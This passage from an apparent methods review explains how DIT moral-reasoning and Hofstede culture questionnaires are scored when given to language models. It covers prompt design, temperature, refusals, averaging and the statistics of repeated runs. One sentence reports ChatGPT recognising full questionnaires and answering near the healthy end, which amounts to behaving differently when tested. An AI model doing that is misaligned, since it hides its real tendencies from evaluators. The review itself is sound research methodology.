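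The article does not state the unit of P in this sum, but it can't be the usual score from 0 to 95. Rest and his colleagues multiply the second part by three because it varies about a third as much as P, and they want the two parts to count equally. Usual P-scores have a standard deviation of roughly 12 to 17, while the second part can hardly go above 2 or below -2 before it is multiplied. Multiplying by three makes sense if P is the average number of points per dilemma, from 0 to 10.

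Two invented respondents both have a P-score of 40, or 4 points per dilemma. On a scale where 5 means great importance, the first rates postconventional items 4.0 on average and personal-interest items 3.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The second part of the score is therefore 3 × (4.0 − 3.1)/1.2 = 2.25, and adding this to the 4 points gives 6.25. The second respondent rates both kinds of item 4.0 on average, so the second part is zero and the sum is 4.

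The last step converts these sums to the scale of the P-score. Rest and his colleagues adjusted N2 so that it had the same mean and standard deviation as P in a reference sample of 1,115 people. Suppose the unadjusted sums in such a sample have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and the P-scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. The first respondent's sum is half a standard deviation above the mean, which gives an N2 of 40 + 7.5 = 47.5. The second respondent's sum is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean, which gives an N2 of 40 − 6 = 34.

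Because of the adjustment, N2 has no natural zero and can be negative. The lowest score at Salisbury was −4.3. Calculating a comparable N2 therefore requires figures from the reference sample as well as the respondent's answers.

Researchers who give the test to a model also need to check the direction of the rating scale. On the printed DIT-2, 1 means great importance and 5 means none, while in Tanmay and colleagues' prompt, 5 means great importance. Entering printed-scale ratings into the formula without reversing them gives the second part the wrong sign. The first invented respondent's score would then fall from 47.5 to 20.5, and the P-score would not reveal the mistake because it would stay the same.

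N2 and P usually rank people in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 in two large samples. They can still produce different rankings when scores are close. *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots* (Han and Chua, 2026) reports that, of four chatbots, ChatGPT 5 has the highest P-score and Claude 4 has the highest N2, both by small margins.

Rest and his colleagues compared N2 with P on data from well-known earlier studies. N2 separated levels of education more sharply and was more sensitive to courses in ethics. It correlated about as well as P with moral comprehension and social behaviour, and slightly less well with attitudes to civil liberties. But they had tried dozens of indexes on these studies before choosing N2, which makes it look somewhat better than it really is. The fresh sample in *DIT2* gives some independent support. Rescoring the old dilemmas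 with N2, and with new rules for excluding careless respondents, raised the correlation with education from 0.62 to 0.68.

### Catching careless respondents

Someone who answers at random can get a respectable score, so the test needs a way to detect people who do this. Rest and his colleagues had seen answer sheets on which the marks formed a Christmas tree. They check each questionnaire for four problems and discard all of it if any one of them is severe enough.

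1. *Random answers.* A consideration ranked first should not have a lower importance rating than any other. Each item that breaks this rule adds 4 points to an inconsistency total. The same test applies to the second, third and fourth places, leaving out items ranked above them, with 3, 2 and 1 points. If a respondent ranks an item first but rates three others as more important, the total rises by 12. A total above 200 for the five dilemmas disqualifies the respondent.
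2. *Missing answers.* A few gaps are acceptable. More than six missing ranks are not.
3. *Choosing what sounds impressive.* The nonsense considerations, called "M" items for "meaningless", are there for this purpose. They use lofty or complicated language, so they attract people who want a high score but don't follow the arguments. Respondents who give them more than 10 ranking points in total are out.
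4. *Giving the same answer to everything.* Rating 11 of the 12 items identically on two or more dilemmas is enough to disqualify someone.

Rest and his colleagues found the limits by trial and error. They filled in bogus questionnaires, some using a table of random numbers, and looked for limits that would reject these but accept most questionnaires from real respondents.

The choice of limits affects the human norms. The older checks for DIT-1 were stricter and removed 46 of the 200 people in *DIT2*, while the new ones removed 8. The older checks removed 58 per cent of the ninth-graders but only 8 per cent of the graduate and professional students, so the ninth-grade average of 23.0 in the table above comes from about 20 pupils. The people removed may have been careless, or they may have been trying hard and changed their minds between rating and ranking. The new checks kept most of them.

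The first check needs both ratings and rankings, so a researcher who collects only the top four considerations cannot use it. They have to rely largely on the M items to tell a low score from a meaningless one.

### Objections to the test and the theory

*Culture and religion.* Critics have long accused Kohlberg of treating the values of individualistic Western societies as the highest point of human development. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, his successors no longer assume that the stages are universal, treat similarity between cultures as a question for research, and accept that communities can develop different moralities through debate. But the scoring has not changed to match. An appeal to individual rights earns points wherever the respondent lives. An appeal to God's will earns none if the respondent considers God's will beyond question, because postconventional thinking is defined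 partly by openness to criticism. Winder (2009), in *Macromorality and Mormons*, concluded that the maintaining-norms grouping does not adequately explain the scores of religiously orthodox people and may be misnamed.

DIT scores show no sign of bias against women. Cooper and Schwartz (2007), in *Moral Judgment and Student Discipline*, cite a 1986 review by Stephen Thoma in which gender accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in scores. In the norms of Gungordu and colleagues, women have higher postconventional and N2 scores than men at every level of education and in every age group. These results don't address the complaint that a theory centred on justice leaves out care for particular people. Defenders say Kohlberg's approach is mainly about "macromorality", the laws and institutions that let strangers cooperate. They say it covers less of the loyalty and care between people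 who know each other, so by their account a P-score reveals little about how someone treats a friend.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others argue that moral judgements come largely from quick intuitions and emotions, which Kohlberg ignored. Rest and his colleagues reply that every theory has to start somewhere and that Kohlberg admitted the limits of his. They add that the DIT, unlike an interview, does not depend on people's ability to explain themselves. That is true, but a person could still decide by instinct and then give the highest ranks to whichever considerations support the decision.

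Evidence about behaviour is more useful here. *DIT2* cites a review in which 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and professional decision-making were significantly related to DIT scores (the Center's web page gives 37). *Alchemy and Beyond* reports moderate correlations, from 0.32 to 0.42, but one of its three measures of "prosocial" behaviour is the prestige of the respondent's job, which is a strange choice.

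*Verbal ability.* Postconventional considerations are often abstract, so good readers may simply prefer them. In 1995 the psychologists Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow called the DIT "simply another way of measuring verbal ability". In response, Rest and colleagues cite older studies that statistically controlled for general ability. In one of these, DIT scores still correlated at 0.51 with moral comprehension and 0.36 with support for civil liberties.

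At Salisbury, N2 had a correlation of 0.30 with scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admission test. The university took this as evidence that the DIT was valid, though Sanders and her colleagues would have taken it as support for their objection. At that correlation, verbal scores account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in N2. The share would probably be larger in a group with a wider range of ability than the undergraduates of one university. Verbal skill very likely helps people score higher on the DIT, but the test does not seem to measure only verbal skill.

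Emler, Resnick and Malone argued in 1983 that differences between adults in moral reasoning are really differences in political outlook, so a high score is just a sign of liberal views. *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) compared members of two churches with different religious and political outlooks. DIT scores, political identity and religious belief each helped to predict members' opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech, and together they had a multiple correlation of 0.79 with those opinions. The *DIT2* study found the same pattern in students. N2 still had a correlation of 0.51 with support for civil rights after allowing for politics and religious fundamentalism.

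This is good evidence that the DIT measures more than the political label people give themselves. But *DIT2* measured politics with only one question, which had five options from liberal to conservative. People who choose the same option can differ widely in their views on rights, so some of the remaining correlation may still be political.

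## How are a model's answers collected and averaged?

A person who takes the VSM or the DIT gets a printed form and fills it in once. With a language model, the researcher has to decide how to present the form, what to accept as an answer and how many answers to collect. The scoring rubrics don't cover these decisions, and researchers have made them in very different ways.

### Presenting the items

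Most VSM prompts contain one item and its five options. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* turned item 2 into an unfinished sentence, "In choosing an ideal job, having a boss you can respect is", followed by the options. A system prompt told the model to answer as an average person from a named country, make one choice and always include a number.

On paper, respondents see all ten features of the ideal job together and can weigh job security against promotion before they circle anything. A model that sees one item at a time can't make such comparisons, even though every VSM formula is built from differences between items.

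Putting the whole form in one prompt restores the comparison but makes the questionnaire easier to recognise. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) cast chatbots as psychotherapy clients and then gave them clinical questionnaires. On a worry scale from 16 to 80, ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 80 when it received one question per turn and 16 when it received them all at once. ChatGPT often recognised complete questionnaires and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale. This doesn't happen with every model, as Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 76 and 80 under the same two conditions. The effect may well be smaller on the VSM, which has no healthy end.

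The DIT leaves less choice about how to divide the test into prompts, because a model needs all twelve considerations in front of it to rank them. Tanmay and colleagues put the story, the considerations and all three tasks into one prompt. GPT-3, the oldest model they tested, could not produce a coherent reply, so they dropped the ratings and asked it only for a decision and the top four considerations. GPT-3 then often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content.

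### A number, an explanation or a probability

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, gave ten models moral questions with a seven-point scale and told them to reply with only the number. The prompts in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* asked for the number of the chosen option and a reason. The reason can change the number only if the model writes it first, because what a model writes is affected only by the text that comes before it.

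Forcing a model to answer with a number can also create a preference where there was none. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites spot checks from an earlier benchmark in which five of six free-text replies from GPT-4 favoured neither option. The studies of forced choice it reviews had mixed results. In one, cultural differences grew stronger when models could answer freely. In another, forced and open answers were fairly consistent. In a third, correcting for the order and labels of the options moved the models' choices towards random.

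Researchers who want to study a model's explanation of its answer can have other models classify it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), models responded to six dilemmas, including Heinz's, and a judge model assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's stages. The study used three judge models to check agreement between them. This method is closer to Kohlberg's interview than to the DIT, and the assigned stage depends on the judge as well as on the model being tested.

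Researchers can also calculate the average without collecting written answers. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer is a single digit, the researcher can read off the probabilities of 1 to 5 and calculate the average exactly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this where possible because it removes the random variation between repeated answers. The method doesn't work if the model has to reason before answering, and according to Didenko and colleagues, commercial services rarely reveal the probabilities.

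Suppose a model gives item 7 of the VSM probabilities of 0.40 for answer 2, 0.35 for answer 3 and 0.25 for answer 4. The most likely answer is 2. The mean is

0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.85

Item 7 has a weight of 35 in the power distance formula, so using the mean answer instead of the most likely one raises the same model's score by 0.85 × 35, or about 30 points. That is nearly three-quarters of the published gap between the United States and Mexico.

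### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks an answer. At 1, the model uses these probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the most likely options, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of answer 2 to 0.46 and cuts that of answer 4 to 0.18, giving a mean of 2.72. At 0 the mean is 2. Collecting more answers at each temperature does not bring these means closer together.

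Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make their results reproducible. Tanmay and colleagues did this, and *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* did too, then averaged three calls per prompt. Three calls at temperature 0 will usually give the same response, but Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of a large model at that setting produced 80 different texts.

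Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because the score then no longer describes the model at the setting people use. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from one-third to 1 across the questions. Its average score at temperature 1 is two-thirds. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which removes the noise but raises the average to three-quarters.

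Masoud and colleagues report that temperature and a related setting have a large effect on GPT-3.5, but this is more likely a mistake in the paper than a real effect. The average rank correlation between the model's scores and the published country scores was −0.39 under one combination of settings and 0.39 under another. Yet both combinations make the model pick its most likely answer nearly every time, and the paper prints identical item averages for them.

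### Refusals and unreadable replies

Bolzoni and Capraro left refusals blank and averaged the remaining answers. This doesn't bias the average if refusing is unrelated to the answer the model would otherwise give, but that seems doubtful in their data. When they asked whether it is acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, Claude Fable 5 answered all 50 times when the victim was a man but only 34 of 50 times when the victim was a woman. These refusals look a lot like disapproval. If the 34 answers averaged 3, for example, counting the 16 refusals as 1 ("strongly disagree") would lower the average to 2.36.

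Another option is to replace unreadable replies with a fixed score. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* counts each one as a 3, the middle option. When the researchers asked for replies in Chinese, 24 per cent of those from one version of Llama 2 were unreadable, and they switched that model to English replies. At that rate, an item whose readable answers were all 1 would average 1.48 instead of 1. If the item had a weight of 35 in the dimension score, the substitution alone would move that score by about 17 points.

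Masoud and colleagues could not calculate long-term orientation for Llama 2 because it did not answer the question about how proud a Chinese or Arab person is of their country. For a version of the model trained further on Chinese, their text reports the answer "very proud", which scores 1, but their table lists 0 for both groups, a value that is not on the scale. Using 0 instead of 1 would lower the long-term orientation score by 25 points.

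On the DIT, a refusal can remove a whole dilemma from the average. Tanmay and colleagues dropped the dilemma about a doctor and a painkiller overdose because most models didn't respond to it. Google's PaLM-2 also gave no response to the dilemma about an escaped prisoner, on which every model scored poorly. Its P-score of 52.24 is an average over eight dilemmas, while the other models' scores are averages over nine. Over the same eight, GPT-4's score rises from 55.68 to 58.81, so skipping a hard dilemma can raise a model's score by about three points.

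### Items that need a body or a country

Items 15 to 19 all ask about something a model may not have. The most accurate reply to item 18 is arguably "As an AI, I have no health", but the rubric doesn't allow for that answer. Masoud and colleagues put the five items to GPT-4 directly in English, then asked it to answer as an American, a Chinese and an Arab person. On each item, GPT-4 gave the same answer for all three personas.

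| Item | Dimension and weight | Asked directly | As each of the three personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15. Feeling nervous or tense | Uncertainty avoidance, 40 | Never (5) | Sometimes (3) |
| 16. Being happy | Indulgence, 40 | Always (1) | Usually (2) |
| 17. Being prevented from doing what one wants | Indulgence, 40 | Sometimes (3) | Sometimes (3) |
| 18. State of health | Uncertainty avoidance, 40 | Very good (1) | Good (2) |
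| 19. Pride in one's country | Long-term orientation, 25 | Very proud (1) | Very proud (1) |

The health and nervousness items enter the uncertainty avoidance formula as 40(m18 − m15). This term is 40(1 − 5) = −160 for the direct answers and 40(2 − 3) = −40 for the personas. The 120-point rise is the same for all three nationalities, so it can't reflect GPT-4's information about their cultures. On these items, the personas only made the model answer as a human being.

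*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* enters a 3 for two of the four uncertainty avoidance items without asking the model, which makes their term in the formula zero. The score then depends only on items 21 and 24, about managers' answers and company rules.

Some researchers reword items to fit a model. Khadangi and colleagues changed phrases such as "over the past week" to "over your recent interactions with users". The reworded items are easier for a chatbot to answer, but no human group has answered them.

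A persona prompt keeps the original wording and supplies the missing facts, but it also changes the question. With a persona, GPT-4's answer of "sometimes" is an estimate of how often other people feel nervous.

The kind of persona also affects how much the answers vary. A prompt for "an average person from Japan" calls for a typical answer, so the answers will probably vary little. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* instead uses descriptions of 54 people, covering nine nationalities, two genders and the ages 25, 35 and 45. This allows some variation within each country, but the descriptions omit education and occupation, which Hofstede's matched samples are supposed to hold constant.

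### What each average estimates

Researchers average over several things, sometimes all in one study, and each average answers a different question.

| Averaged over | What the average estimates | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one prompt | The expected answer to that exact prompt at that temperature | Switching between opposite answers |
| Option orders | The answer with the effects of position evened out | A habit of picking a certain position |
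| Paraphrases | The answer to the question's meaning, if the paraphrases really share it | Dependence on one phrase |
| Personas | The model's picture of a group, given the researcher's mix of personas | Differences within the group |
| Languages | A blend across languages, usually with equal weights | What users of any one language get |
| Dilemmas | A general tendency across moral problems | Strong results on some and weak ones on others |

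Tanmay and colleagues averaged results over dilemmas and over 48 prompts per dilemma, which combined eight orders of the twelve considerations with all six orders of the three possible decisions. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* includes an average over 20 languages for each country. Japan's average therefore combines replies to Japanese-persona prompts in Bengali, Swahili and 18 other languages, though few people would use the model that way.

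An average over several questions can also fail to describe the answers to any of them. In Bolzoni and Capraro's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the highest rating, 7, every time to torturing a woman, torturing a man and abusing a man to prevent the apocalypse. Its ratings for abusing a woman averaged 1.48. The average over all four questions is 5.62, between "somewhat agree" and "moderately agree". Didenko and colleagues found something similar in earlier work on two Russian models, which looked moderate on average because they made individualist choices in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others.

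With a limited budget, varying the prompt is usually better than repeating it. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Why 50 runs are not 50 respondents

People give different answers because they have had different lives, but runs of the same model differ only because of the random choices made while it writes. Often they don't differ at all. DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 in all 200 of Bolzoni and Capraro's runs, and Llama 4 Scout answered 1 in all 200. Even when a model's answers vary, they tend to vary less than people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), moral ratings of a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves had a standard deviation of 1.46 among human participants and 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini.

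Raising the temperature can make the answers vary more, but it doesn't make each run equivalent to a separate respondent. If the researcher asks every item in a fresh chat, the answers grouped as "run 7" have no connection with each other, so shuffling the answers to one item among the runs would change nothing. With real respondents, shuffling would destroy the correlations between items that are used to calculate Cronbach's alpha.

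More runs do make the average more precise. In the earlier example, with a mean of 2.85, the answers have a standard deviation of 0.79, so the average of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.11, or about 4 points of power distance. This is how much the result would typically vary if someone repeated the same 50 runs. It does not indicate how the model would answer another question on the same subject.

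Researchers usually want to generalise beyond the exact questions, and for that they have to calculate the uncertainty across items. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions it could have contained. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance between the questions' true averages, and W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Extra runs increase K, which shrinks only W/K. Once W/K is much smaller than V, further repetition is almost useless.

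Suppose a model answers nine DIT dilemmas in 48 versions each. The dilemmas' true average scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, and scores on different versions of the same dilemma have a standard deviation of 16. The formula gives a standard error of about 4.1. A researcher who wrongly treats all 432 scores as independent gets about 1.0. Running 1,000 versions of each dilemma instead of 48 would reduce the correct figure only to 4.0.

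Didenko and colleagues ran each of 225 scenarios 30 times at temperature 0, and the answers hardly varied between repeats. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made their standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Bolzoni and Capraro use both approaches in their paper. In one experiment, they averaged the repeated answers to each phrase and then compared 20 phrases with 20 others. Treating each phrase as one observation is right for a general claim about stereotypes. In the experiment on violence, they treated the 50 answers to each question as independent and found, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a t-statistic of −35 for abuse of a woman compared with abuse of a man. This is very strong evidence that the model responds differently to those two sentences, but showing a general tendency to protect women would require many more sentences.

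When a model answers as different personas, one persona's answers to different questions are also related. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected answers to up to 116 survey questions for each of up to 2,700 biographies, and its conclusions held after the researchers allowed for dependence within both questions and biographies. For simpler cases, *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that resamples all the answers to a question as a block.

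These methods don't work well for a single VSM dimension, which has only four items. Each item has its own place in the formula, so the four can't be treated as interchangeable samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against using the usual large-sample formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. A researcher can report how much a VSM score varies between runs, but should make clear that the result applies only to these questions in this wording.

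### Average first or score first

A VSM score is a weighted sum of answers, so if every run is complete, averaging the answers and then applying the formula gives the same result as scoring each run and averaging the scores. If a run is missing some answers, a researcher who averages answers first can still use the rest of that run, but one who scores each run separately has to discard it.

The equality also does not hold if the researcher changes scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 100 to 100 before averaging. Suppose two runs have power distance scores of 60 and −40. Their average is 10, but changing the −40 to 0 first gives 30.

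Rescaling can distort an average if the researcher stretches each set of results separately, so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 100. Applying the same fixed formula to every score avoids this problem. Suppose a model's raw scores for three countries are 10, 20 and 60 in English and 0, 90 and 100 in Chinese. Averaging the two languages and then rescaling gives the second country a score of 67, while rescaling each language first gives it 55. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* reports scores "normalized to a scale between 0 and 100" without giving the formula, so a reader can't tell whether its averages have this problem.

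The DIT's P-score behaves like the VSM formulas because it adds up points for ranks, but the N2 score doesn't, because it divides by the standard deviation of the respondent's ratings. Suppose postconventional items average one point above personal-interest items in every run, and the ratings in each run have a standard deviation of 1.2. The second part of N2 is then 3 × 1/1.2 = 2.5. Averaging the ratings over many runs cancels some of the random variation, so the standard deviation might fall to 0.8, which would raise the second part to 3.75. With the reference figures used earlier, this adds 7.5 points to the final score without any change in the model's answers. Researchers should therefore calculate N2 for each run and then average the scores.

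### Is it legitimate to average these answers?

All of these calculations treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although the numbers only show the order of the answers. In item 19, the options are "very proud", "fairly proud", "somewhat proud", "not very proud" and "not proud at all". Many English speakers would struggle to say how "fairly" differs from "somewhat", but the formula gives that step the same 25 points as the others.

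The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued in 1946 that, strictly speaking, ordered categories like these should not be averaged. A comparison of means can depend on the spacing between categories. Suppose one model always answers 3, while another answers 1 in 40 per cent of runs and 4 in the rest. The second has the lower mean, 2.8 against 3. But if the step from "moderate" to "little" importance is twice as large as the others, answer 4 should count as 5, and the second model has the higher mean, 3.4 against 3.

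The published country scores are built from averages, so anyone who wants to use them has little choice but to average answers too. Uneven spacing between the answer options also matters less when two groups' answers are spread over the options in a similar way, because it then distorts both averages by about the same amount. This is a reasonable defence of averaging for large human samples, but a much weaker one when a model gives the same answer every time and the human group uses all five options.

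Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by publishing how often the model chose each option. They can also use tests that depend only on rank order, as Bolzoni and Capraro did alongside their t-tests. The median doesn't require an assumption about spacing either, but it is too coarse to replace the mean in the VSM formulas. For the model with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the median answer is 3. Shifting slightly more than 0.10 of probability from answer 3 to answer 2 would lower the median to 2 and change power distance by 35 points.

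## What have culture scores of models shown?

Researchers began giving Hofstede's questions to language models in 2022. Most studies since then have concluded that models lean towards American or Western values. That conclusion often depends on how a study compares the model with people, in large part because the VSM's constants are unknown. Developers have since replaced nearly all the models tested.

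### From 2022 to 2024

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* tested three models that could fill in a missing word but not hold a conversation: mBERT, XLM and XLM-R. The researchers turned each question into a sentence with a gap and compared the probabilities of opposite words, such as "important" and "unimportant". They did this in 13 languages, each representing one country, without mentioning a nationality. Because they used probabilities, they did not need repeated runs.

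For each dimension, the study then compared the models' ranking of the 13 countries with Hofstede's. The rank correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.38, and none was statistically significant. With 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate agreement. But the models didn't agree with each other either. On masculinity, the correlation between mBERT and XLM was −0.41, although both were trained on Wikipedia. XLM-R's individualism and masculinity scores for Malaysia were both exactly zero, probably because the method found no difference between the job questions in Malay.

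Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, asked ChatGPT how an average American, Chinese, German, Japanese or Spanish person would answer. They prompted it in English for all five countries and also in the local language for the last four, repeating each question until they got a clear answer. For each country, they ranked ChatGPT's six dimension scores and compared the ranking with that of the country's published scores. In English, the correlation was 0.70 for the United States and −0.77 for China. They concluded that ChatGPT was strongly aligned with American culture, but a correlation of 0.70 across only six dimensions is not statistically significant.

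The order of the dimensions also depends on the constants, which Cao and colleagues set to zero. Based on their published scores, setting the constant for long-term orientation to 100 for every country would have lowered the American correlation to 0.06 and raised the Chinese one to −0.03. Because the correlations can shift this much without any change in ChatGPT's answers, the American lead is weak evidence.

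Masoud and colleagues avoided this problem in their Cultural Alignment Test (posted in 2023, published in 2025). They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, averaging five runs, and checked whether each model ranked the United States, China and the Arab countries correctly on each dimension. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. GPT-4 averaged 0.11, both when the prompt's language represented the country and when an English prompt named a nationality. GPT-3.5 averaged −0.06 with languages and −0.39 with nationalities, and Llama 2 averaged −0.73 with nationalities.

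They nevertheless credited GPT-4 with a good grasp of Chinese culture because it ranked China correctly on four of the six dimensions. A random ordering of the three countries would do at least that well about one time in ten, and the study had nine combinations of model and country. GPT-4 also ranked the United States and the Arab countries incorrectly on all six dimensions, so it must have swapped or tied them on the four where it had China right.

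Masoud and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with a version that had further training in Chinese. When they asked how often a Chinese person is happy, the original answered "usually" and the Chinese version "never". That difference alone makes the Chinese version's indulgence score 120 points lower than the original's.

*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) measured how far a model's scores moved when conditions such as the language changed, rather than which country they were nearest to. It tested three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Qwen and Mixtral 8x7B, with ten runs for each of its 54 personas in English and Chinese. The unit was the typical difference between real countries. Switching from English to Chinese moved the scores by 0.58 to 1.36 units, and shuffling the answer options moved them by 0.23 to 1.03.

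The study concludes that language and model size are the main influences on the scores. For Qwen 14B, however, shuffling the answer options had a clearly larger effect than changing the language, and for Mixtral the two effects were about equal. As evidence for the influence of size, the study reports that models of the same family often had quite different scores, and that pairs with very different scores often also differed a lot on a general knowledge exam. It attributes this to larger models understanding the questions better, which is plausible, but six models are too few to establish it.

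### Three larger studies from 2025

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (April 2025) tested ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V2.5, GLM-4 9B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each model answered as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages, with three runs per combination. The scores were similar for all 20 countries and close to the middle of the scale.

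By plain distance, the models' scores were closest to India's. But India's published scores are near the average of all the countries, so a model that gives middling answers will match India whatever it has learned about Indians. The study therefore uses a ratio:

Deviation ratio = (country's distance from the average of all countries) ÷ (model's distance from the country)

Which country ranks first depends on the measure. By this measure, the United States ranks first with 1.99, ahead of Germany with 1.13, and Bangladesh ranks last with 0.59.

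A model that ignored the nationality and always returned the average human scores would get a ratio of exactly 1 for every country, a baseline the study doesn't discuss. Only five countries are above 1, three of them (Japan, India and Spain) by 0.03 or less. For the other 15, the human average would have been a better guess than the models' attempts to answer as a local.

The study links the American lead to the amount of English text on the web, since countries whose languages have more web content tend to have higher ratios. This correlation depends largely on the United States, which is far ahead of every other country on both measures.

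In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (*Computational Linguistics*, July 2026), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn combined the 24 VSM questions with 39 from the World Values Survey. Between November 2024 and April 2025, they tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and a Qwen model. They ran every prompt ten times at temperature 1 and twice at temperature 0. Fluent first-language speakers checked the translations into ten languages.

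For the VSM, the table shows how well a model's scores for 11 countries correlated with the published scores on each dimension, averaged over the ten models. These correlations don't depend on the constant C, but a high one does not show that the differences between countries are the right size.

| Dimension | Local language, no nationality | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
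|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Power distance followed the same pattern in some models. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.43 and then to 0.82. Some results also differed from the averages. With English prompts that named a nationality, Qwen had a correlation of 0.84 for individualism and −0.08 for indulgence.

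These results conflict with *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, which found individualism and indulgence harder for models to match than power distance. The two studies measured different things, and a model can rank countries correctly on individualism but still make the differences between them far too small.

Luther and Brown (December 2025) tried to follow the VSM manual, which they read as requiring at least 20 respondents and ten countries. They met the first requirement but compared the scores with only two countries, the United States and China. They collected 20 complete questionnaires for each way of prompting GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They prompted the models in English and Chinese, and in each language asked them to answer as an American, as a Chinese person, or with no nationality specified.

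When prompted in English with no assigned nationality, five of the six models scored closer to the United States than to China. DeepSeek-V3 was the closest to the United States, with a total distance of 68.5 points across the six dimensions, compared with 298.5 from China. GPT-4 was closer to China, at 127.75 points, than to the United States, at 191.75.

These distances depend on the constants, which Luther and Brown chose so that the range of the models' own scores on each dimension was centred on 50. This removes any tendency that all the models share, and it also favours the United States. An imaginary respondent who scored 50 on every dimension would be 109 points from the United States and 159 from China. By their cut-offs, this respondent would have a "soft alignment" with the United States.

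On average, the six models' English scores were 109 points from the United States, the same distance as the imaginary respondent's, and 225 points from China. With these constants, the study gives better evidence that the models differ from China than that they resemble the United States.

### JEV and a measure without constants

In the most recent VSM study, Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, a model released in September 2026. They gave it the questions in English and Arabic, with Saudi personas, American personas and no persona. They formatted the requests in eight ways and sent each prompt 30 times per format, which gave 288,000 answers.

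They never compared a score of JEV's directly with a country's score. Instead, they subtracted the American personas' scores from the Saudi personas' scores, which cancels the constants, and compared the result with the difference between the two countries in Hofstede's data. If d is the list of JEV's six differences and h is the list of Hofstede's, their two main measures are:

Share = (d · h) ÷ |h|²

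Discrepancy = |d − h| ÷ |h|

Here d · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The share measures how far the personas differ in the direction in which the countries differ. The discrepancy also counts differences in any other direction. It is 0 for a perfect match and 100 per cent for personas that don't differ at all.

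| Dimension | Saudi Arabia minus United States, Hofstede | The same with newer Saudi scores | JEV's personas, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +32 | +36.8 |
| Individualism | −66 | −43 | −73.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | −19 | +9.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +18 | +15.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | +1 | −33.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −54 | −43.2 |

With Hofstede's scores, d · h is about 7,751 and |h|² is 8,897, so the share is 87 per cent. Individualism alone contributes 4,858 of the 7,751. The discrepancy is 62 per cent, mainly because JEV reverses the difference in long-term orientation. Its Saudi personas are prouder of their country and care more about doing a service to a friend, and each of these answers lowers their long-term orientation score by about 19 points.

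JEV also seems to exaggerate the gap in indulgence, but this depends on which human scores are used. Asseri and Asseri repeated the comparison with Saudi scores from a 2021 study by Almutairi, Heller and Yen, shown in the third column. By those scores, JEV's gap is slightly too small. The overall share rises to 104 per cent and the discrepancy to 69 per cent.

Asseri and Asseri also tried Masoud and colleagues' ranking test. JEV put the two countries in the right order on four of the six dimensions, but random guessing would do at least as well about a third of the time. With only two countries, the ranking test is too crude to detect the differences that the other measures do.

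Luther and Brown published all their scores, so the same calculation is possible for their six models. The table compares the difference between each model's Chinese and American personas with the difference between the two countries.

| Model | Share, prompts in English | Share, prompts in Chinese | Discrepancy, prompts in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 110% | 76% | 113% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66% | 8% | 85% |
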